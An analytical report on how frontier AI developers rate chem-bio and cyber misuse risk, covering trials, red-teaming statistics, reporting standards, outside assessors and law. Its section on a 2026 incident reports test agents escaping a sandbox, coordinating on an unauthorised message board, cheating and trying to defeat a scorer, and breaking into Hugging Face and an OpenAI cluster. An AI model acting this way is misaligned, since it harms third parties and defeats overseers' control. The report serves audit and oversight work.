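The change of definition could affect the rating. For example, a model might let a team of experts finish three years of work on a new weapon in one year, but be unable to replace the team's leading specialist. That model would arguably meet the old definition and fail the new one. Anthropic's remark about well-resourced attackers does not prove that Mythos 5 was such a model, because its help might have concerned known weapons. An auditor could settle the question by rating the same evidence under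 both definitions. If the ratings differed, the change was more than a clarification.

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion for newer models. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It also concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the public evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from red-teaming, in which people with and without expertise tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and released it with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

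The last column of the table follows from the definitions of the thresholds.

| Model and rating | Evidence | What would have reversed the rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent: High, as a precaution | Nothing definitive; test results treated as a lower bound | Strong evidence that novices gained little |
| Mythos 5: CB-2 not crossed | Significant help to well-resourced attackers, but a judgement that it fell short of CB-2 | Evidence that the model could replace leading specialists throughout a project |
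| Mythos 5.1: CB-2 not crossed | In red-teaming, poor strategic judgement, ideas below expert level and badly calibrated technical advice | Reliable success at all three in the same kind of test |

Failures in red-teaming are limited evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the true success rate for getting expert-level help were 26%, ten independent teams of testers would still all fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zhang notes that the results also depend on the testers and their resources. Repeating the exercise on the same model with different people could therefore lead to a different conclusion.

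Anthropic has also rated some models by comparing them with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic made the same comparison for Claude Sonnet 5 and judged, with some uncertainty, that it would give limited help to attackers who lacked the ability on their own. Such comparisons save work, but if the earlier model's rating was too low, the later ratings repeat the error. A model can also be weaker overall but better at biology.

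### A randomised trial with novices

The virologists and forecasters who overestimated how much LLMs would help novices were predicting the results of Active Site's trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled building a virus. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

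In the LLM group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the other group. If two more people in the LLM group had completed them, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Nine completions are weak evidence of whether LLMs helped. If LLMs made no difference, each of the nine people was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the LLM group was about 24%. If LLMs doubled the chance of finishing, each was about twice as likely to come from the LLM group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by a factor of only 2.5.

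The organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. The rate they observed was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So LLMs could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. OpenAI's definition of High requires "meaningful" help without giving a number. Whether "meaningful" meant a 50% increase or a doubling, the true effect could be above or below the threshold.

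Small gains at each task could compound. If LLMs multiplied the chance of success at each of a project's three independent tasks by 1.42, they would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial showed no sign of this. The same statistical model put the ratio for the core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. However, real projects have more steps than the trial did.

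Other results slightly favour the LLM group. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group than in the internet group reached the stage. In one basic laboratory skill, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). But the researchers compared the groups on four tasks after the first one. If LLMs had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one p-value that low.

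Several features of the trial also affect how well its results apply to a real attack.

| Feature of the trial | Possible error in a rating based on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials | Too high | Attackers would have to obtain their own |
| Some tasks were simpler than real ones, and nobody had to combine them into one project | Too high | A real project has to work from start to finish |
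| The models ran without safety classifiers | Too high for a released product | Classifiers may block dangerous requests |
| It lasted eight weeks, with no study outside sessions | Too low | Attackers could keep trying |
| Participants could not ask other people for help | Too low | Attackers may work in groups |
| Participants mostly used models released by mid-2025 | Too low for newer models | Models have improved since |

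The first two features made the work easier for both groups, so they may have raised both completion rates without changing the ratio between them much.

The trial bears most on the rating for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI released that model during the trial and describes it as part of the same family as o3, which the participants could use. The participants were also novices, the group that the High threshold covers. But the interval is too wide to show whether OpenAI's precaution was necessary. The trial is weaker evidence about CB-1 in Mythos 5, which Anthropic released more than nine months after the trial ended. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, because no participant was an expert trying to develop something new. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

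Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had representatives on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder for anyone to choose a more convenient one later.

### How test design changes a rating

Written tests can make a model seem more dangerous than it is because they do not test practical skill. Zhang describes a study in which novices with LLMs answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who could only search the internet. Some of the models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were also available in the laboratory trial, where the estimated gain was 1.42-fold. The two ratios measure different things, but an auditor should not assume that a fourfold gain in test accuracy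 means a fourfold gain in laboratory performance.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices cannot always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms, so the model gets a clearer request than a beginner would make. Some practical skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

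Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while those who had LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping. Experts who have never watched a novice use a model at a laboratory bench could likewise overestimate how much it helps.

Evaluators can also underrate a model if they use it badly. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The second technique can make a large difference. If a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent answers is correct is

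1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An expert who can recognise the correct answer would therefore get it 88% of the time, while a novice who picks one at random would be right only 10% of the time. Which score is right depends on who the attacker is. Zhang raises the same issue when asking whether evaluators should allow a model five attempts or 100.

In the laboratory trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the model, so more skilled users might have got more help. But the people who used LLMs most did no better at the one task the researchers checked, so encouraging participants to use the models more might not have raised their success rate.

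Developers also assume different attackers. Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from the safety policies of 12 companies. For the most dangerous weapons, Amazon refers to someone who is not an expert in the subject, G42 to someone with only introductory experience in biology, and Microsoft to people with anything from a general science education to a doctorate. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Two companies could therefore test the same model and correctly report opposite results, because it could help someone with a doctorate but not a beginner.

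Zhang recommends that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. An auditor could then check whether the test gave the participants roughly the same advantages. The description would also make it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result by saying the participants were too skilled or had too much time.

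### The STREAM reporting standard

Auditors can find these problems only if developers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories. It asks developers to disclose enough about each chemical or biological evaluation for outsiders to judge its quality and rigour. Developers can use the standard as a checklist when writing a report, and auditors can use it to assess an existing one. It includes examples of reporting that McCaslin and colleagues consider exemplary.

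*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three frontier model reports from the spring of 2025. The developers wrote these reports before the standard existed, so any gaps show what they left out without a list to follow.

If a report states only that a model scored 60% on a biology test and did not cross a threshold, an auditor cannot tell how novices or experts would score, whether the model refused some questions, or whether the evaluators chose the pass mark before they saw the score. The finding would look doubtful if experts scored 30% and the model refused a quarter of the questions, but much sounder if novices with a search engine scored 65%.

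A complete report could still support a wrong rating, because a developer could describe every detail of a written test without explaining why passing it would lead to thousands of deaths. The first version of STREAM also concentrates on benchmarks, whereas Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on red-teaming by people. To judge that evidence, an auditor would need to know how many testers took part, what expertise they had, how long they worked, and what result they had agreed beforehand would count as success.

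## Cyber capability ratings and the incidents of 2026

In cybersecurity, real incidents followed developers' ratings of their models within months, whereas no biological attack has yet put the ratings to the test. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. In July, its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

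### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's framework has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity as well as for biology. A model reaches a level by meeting either of two conditions. A hardened target is one whose owners have strengthened its defences.

| Level | What the model can do | Harm that OpenAI expects |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks | Many more cyberattacks of existing kinds |
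| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Catastrophe, for example from the hacking of military or industrial systems |

As in biology, High mainly concerns how often attacks happen, while Critical involves a worse kind of attack. Both levels describe what a model can do and don't measure how much damage would follow.

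OpenAI also wrote in the framework in April 2025, 15 months before the July breach, that a model with High cyber capability that can work alone for long periods might get past monitoring or out of a sandbox (an isolated computer in which developers run a model's code). The company warned that it could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

OpenAI has described High in different ways. In a later post on cyber resilience, it included models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that helps skilled hackers but cannot work without them might meet that description but fail the framework's automation test. The Frontier Model Forum also says that any threshold for extreme cyber risk is hard to set because defenders keep fixing old flaws while new ones appear.

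### The evidence behind each rating

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that level out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

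The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the consistency test and the new model scored 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The improvement on simulated networks was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating "a conservative deployment posture". Fortune (2026) quotes a less careful post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. An auditor who relied on that post would look for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, although OpenAI had claimed only that it might have.

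The next change of level came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cited preliminary tests and expert assessments but gave no scores.

This precaution was more burdensome than the one in February. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

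By 1 September, OpenAI no longer described the rating as a precaution. It concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and gave more evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
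- Experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February, but it does not cover the whole definition. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the published examples concern browsers and one operating system. OpenAI also said Astra can work without a person "guiding each step", which is a less demanding standard than working without human intervention. An auditor would want to know how many other systems the experts tried, and how often the experts had to step in.

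None of the evidence measures damage. Suppose an attack using one of these flaws costs the owner of each affected computer $5,000. If it reaches 10,000 computers before the software's maker issues a fix, the loss is $50 million. If it reaches 40 million, the loss is $200 billion, the minimum for OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". Astra's test results would be the same in both cases.

### Tests on networks without defenders

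Evaluators get closer to a real attack with a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to take over. The UK's AI Security Institute uses one where the full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

The improvement may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. Still, any success shows that a model can sustain a long attack. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, finishing all 32 steps 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step (0.3^(1/32)).

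The range had no active defenders. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³² ≈ 19%, and a model that finishes 60% of the time without defenders would finish about 12% of the time with them. With a 1% chance of detection per step, the model would finish about 43% of the time. An auditor cannot determine from the range result alone which figure to use.

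OpenAI's own ranges have the same weakness. The company acknowledges that they lack the defences of a hardened target and the clutter of a network in daily use. A model also passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, but a real intruder may get fewer because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, including one with a network that temporarily locks out intruders who set off too many alarms.

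Tests on a cyber range can show how far a model gets into a network, which helps an auditor judge whether the model could cause severe harm. They cannot show how severe the harm would be, because a simulated network has no patients or customers, and no company has to shut down while engineers repair it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach gave OpenAI evidence from a real network with real defenders. The company was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skills, with its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks got out onto the internet and searched Hugging Face for the answers.

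Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained four private code repositories, a limited amount of private data, and passwords and keys for several internal systems. They also used four accounts at other online services. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

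Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents were supposed to work separately but shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat. OpenAI found that this effort gained them nothing, because its version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

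Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's summary of the incident compares that model's size with Sol's but gives no capability rating for it.

An auditor should ask for that rating. The internal model found unknown flaws in real systems and attacked a company without human instruction. If Hugging Face counts as a hardened target, this looks very close to OpenAI's second condition for Critical, and it happened weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The breach is weaker evidence about Sol, because Sol agents repeated an attack that other agents had already worked out, and when one of them tried to go further, Hugging Face's systems denied it access.

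Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI has said several times, but a third internal model from the same family took part in the activity inside OpenAI on 19 July.

### Actual and possible losses

The harm was far below the level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and there are no reports of deaths. Both companies had to investigate and repair their systems, and OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Even if all this had cost $1 billion, the total would have been 0.5% of $200 billion.

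A breach can also be a precursor to something worse. The table separates what happened from what could have followed.

| What the agents reached | What happened | What could have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production servers, passwords and keys | Agents copied limited private data and code | Theft of many users' data, or a long shutdown |
| A private code repository at Hugging Face, which they changed | Nobody released the changed code | Tampered software on users' computers |
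| Administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI | OpenAI rebuilt the cluster | Loss of OpenAI's ability to monitor its models |

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, agrees and thinks it might be the last warning. To quantify that judgement, analysts would have to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also fail, as the nuclear regulator does for precursors.

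With AI agents, that chance depends on the intruder's goal. Suppose changed code has a 20% chance of getting past Hugging Face's reviewers and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing severe harm. For a criminal who tries to release such code, the chance of severe harm is 2%. If agents that break in only to get test answers try to release it in one of every 100 breaches, the chance of severe harm per breach is 0.02%. The breach is therefore a precursor to two different disasters, one caused by criminals and one by the model acting on its own, and each disaster needs a separate estimate.

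The event changes some estimates much more than others. If one assessor had estimated that an AI company's agents would escape and break into another company once in 1,000 years, and another had estimated once in ten, a breach within a year is about 100 times as likely under the second estimate. The event does much less to settle a disagreement about what share of such breaches would end in catastrophe. If one assessor had said 0.1% and another 10%, the probability that a single breach does not end in catastrophe is 99.9% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so seeing one such breach favours the first by a factor of only 1.11.

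If a third pair had disagreed about whether a catastrophe would cost $200 billion or $2 trillion, the breach would give them no reason to change their minds. It mainly tested assumptions about likelihood and containment, and several of those were wrong. The sandbox did not hold, the agents did not keep to their task, and the staff's response failed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

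OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. These claims are plausible, but neither comes from a blind test. While investigating, OpenAI had made its monitoring tools better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June.

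OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a new test in which models can attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The test measures how likely a model is to misbehave in a situation that OpenAI already knows about, and a good result for one model may not apply to the next. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI will not release Astra's successor because that model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

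### Incidents missing from the public record

An auditor searching public records on 15 July 2026 would have found nothing about the incidents that had already occurred. AI agents had reached the internet without permission in May, taken over an internal service at OpenAI in June, and finished their attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

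In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had used "a few accounts" belonging to other people during other evaluations, and that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. It has since disclosed more incidents, and outside researchers have found others. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems broke into places they should not have.

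On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering and misleading the public. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI has publicly disclosed or outside researchers have found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office also alleges unauthorised access to government databases that hold sensitive health information, and that no court has tested the allegations.

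OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. The state accuses the company of obstructing the investigation and says it has not answered detailed questions about the 80 incidents.

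Those details matter because the count doesn't measure severity. A loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an agent taking over a company's servers. The state's argument is also mostly about containment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The lawsuit mentions attacks on power grids and hospitals only as future possibilities.

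If the claim is true, it would change an auditor's estimates in two ways. Suppose that there were 80 similar, independent incidents and that none did severe harm. The 95% upper bound on the share of such incidents that do severe harm would be

1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

With one known incident, the same bound is 95%, so the longer record makes each incident look less dangerous but incidents look far more common. At a share of 3.7%, about three of another 80 incidents would be expected to cause severe harm. An auditor who used the longer record to lower the estimated danger of each incident, but kept the old estimate of how often incidents happen, would underestimate the total risk.

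The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Hugging Face noticed intruders on dozens of its servers, but an account owner might never notice an agent that only read the account's contents. If small incidents are more likely to go unrecorded, the average recorded incident is more severe than the average incident overall. The opposite would be true if companies were quicker to disclose harmless cases than serious ones.

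The outside investigation in August could not settle how many incidents there had been. OpenAI defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues list dates from 26 June, which still leaves out the first signs in May. The Decoder reports that METR has since said a fuller investigation would require investigators to interview staff, read complete records of what the agents did, run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI has now agreed to give four outside assessors access to some of this material.

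## Outside assessors of frontier developers' risk ratings

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, not whether OpenAI had rated its models correctly. Someone who checks a rating can do any of four jobs:

- Confirm the procedure: did the developer follow its own policy?
- Repeat the tests: does the model get similar scores when somebody else tests it?
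- Examine the reasoning: does the evidence support the rating?
- Issue an independent rating: how dangerous does the assessor think the model is?

Suppose a developer's policy is to rate a model High if it scores at least 60% on a biology test, and a new model scores 50%. An assessor who only confirmed that the developer followed its procedure would find nothing wrong. An assessor who repeated the test with better prompts might get 65%, which would show that the rating was too low. An assessor who examined the reasoning could ask why the threshold is 60%. Only an assessor who issued an independent rating would have to estimate how much harm the model could do.

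### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and control the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company does not mention it, to 100%.

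Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part closest to severity rating. No company combined severity with probability when defining how much risk it would accept.

The table gives the results for commitments that involve outsiders.

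| Commitment | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| External audit or review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders vet the test methods or contribute to them | No company above 25% |
| The company will not interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% for all 12 |

The high scores for external audit are mostly for audits of procedure, which a company could pass even if its severity rating were badly wrong. G42 promises annual audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic plans roughly annual reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

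One criterion more closely related to the rating itself is whether outsiders validate the company's risk models, its accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Anthropic did best because it expects its security auditors to validate its analysis of threats such as theft, but it made no such commitment for its main risks, which include biological weapons.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded companies' documents and did not assess what the companies do or whether their risk ratings are right. A company can score well for having capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The documents also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that the study had graded. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI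 had helped write G42's framework.

Broader scorecards have a similar limit. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads in risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. A company could do both and still draw the wrong conclusion from its test results.

### Reviews of particular ratings

Outsiders have reviewed some individual assessments in more depth. Anyone can download and further train gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, so OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level for biology or cybersecurity.

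To review the method, METR (2025) read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from an older model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. It also questioned the researchers. METR then made 17 recommendations, limited to what OpenAI could do within 14 working days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them.

METR recommended, among other things, that OpenAI give clear criteria for the pass mark on its biology tests. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, could determine whether a later model was rated High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasons for them. It had not asked METR to judge whether its thresholds were valid, and METR gave no verdict on the rating. Without the pass mark, an outsider who checks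 a score still cannot tell whether it supports the rating.

SecureBio tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, itself. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. After the release, SecureBio also found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. Both results could change an estimate of how many people might get dangerous help, but SecureBio's summary doesn't estimate how much harm those people could do with it or give an opinion on OpenAI's rating.

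METR assessed one of Anthropic's risk ratings, though not one about misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) saw non-public material as well as the report, and agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

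Much of that evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and too few answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The lack of reports is better evidence than the absence of a biological attack would be, because many customers would like to automate their research and some would probably announce it if they succeeded, whereas attackers are few and secretive. Still, the model had been out for only about three months.

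Anthropic's report also dealt with chemical and biological weapons, which METR's review did not cover. A different review did, and the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the CB-2 threshold for help with new weapons. They had seen only the published evidence, so they could check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its account of the tests, but not whether that account was complete.

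They also criticised Anthropic for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks.

| Assessment | Evidence | Verdict on the developer's rating |
|---|---|---|
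| METR on misuse of gpt-oss-120b | Draft paper, description of training data, transcripts | None |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol's biological abilities | Its own tests of the model | None in the summary |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic | Anthropic's report and non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Outside review of CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 | Published evidence only | Agreed |

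### How much an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits.

At Level 1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, Level 2 for the most advanced. They consider Levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Such an audit would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries, according to The Decoder's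 *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Misuse is one of the four kinds of risk that these audits would cover. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would have to test, for example, a claim that the company's model could not help anyone kill thousands of people.

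However, the levels describe how thoroughly auditors can verify what a company says. At Level 4, an auditor could be sure that a developer had reported every biological test truthfully, but would still have no record of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate the deaths such attacks would cause.

Assessing the whole company can still reveal faults that a test of the model would miss. Anthropic disclosed one in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. An outsider who tested only the public product would have found the filters working.

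OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give assessors deeper access than METR had for gpt-oss-120b. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and unreleased models, and talk to the staff responsible. ITPro describes what each organisation will examine.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
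| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and alignment problems |

None of these tasks includes estimating how much harm criminals could do with a model. Apollo's work could affect misuse ratings indirectly, because a model that hides its abilities would score too low on tests of dangerous skills. The other three could also find problems that make a test result less reliable. But OpenAI could receive four favourable reports without anyone having checked its severity ratings for biological or cyber misuse.

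### What the law requires

OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no law then required outside evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to test the model, while the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator can therefore fulfil its role under the Code without judging the developer's severity rating.

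California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could also follow its framework exactly and still underrate a model's risk if the framework is badly designed.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much these audits can help check severity ratings depends on what the auditor must give an opinion on. If the auditor only has to confirm that a developer followed its own framework, the developer with the 60% pass mark would pass every year. To detect the underrating, the auditor would also need the power to question the pass mark and repeat the test.

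### Time, money and the right to publish

Assessors often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to test Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment. A short test is more likely to underrate a model than overrate it, because testers have less time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full abilities.

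Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that assessors accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". The National Research Council was in a stronger bargaining position when it reviewed the Kansas laboratory assessment, because Congress had blocked the construction money until the review was complete. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

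Financial ties can also influence an assessor. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but uses free access and computing credits from developers. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, which is placing evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, although Brundage says these donors want more accountability.

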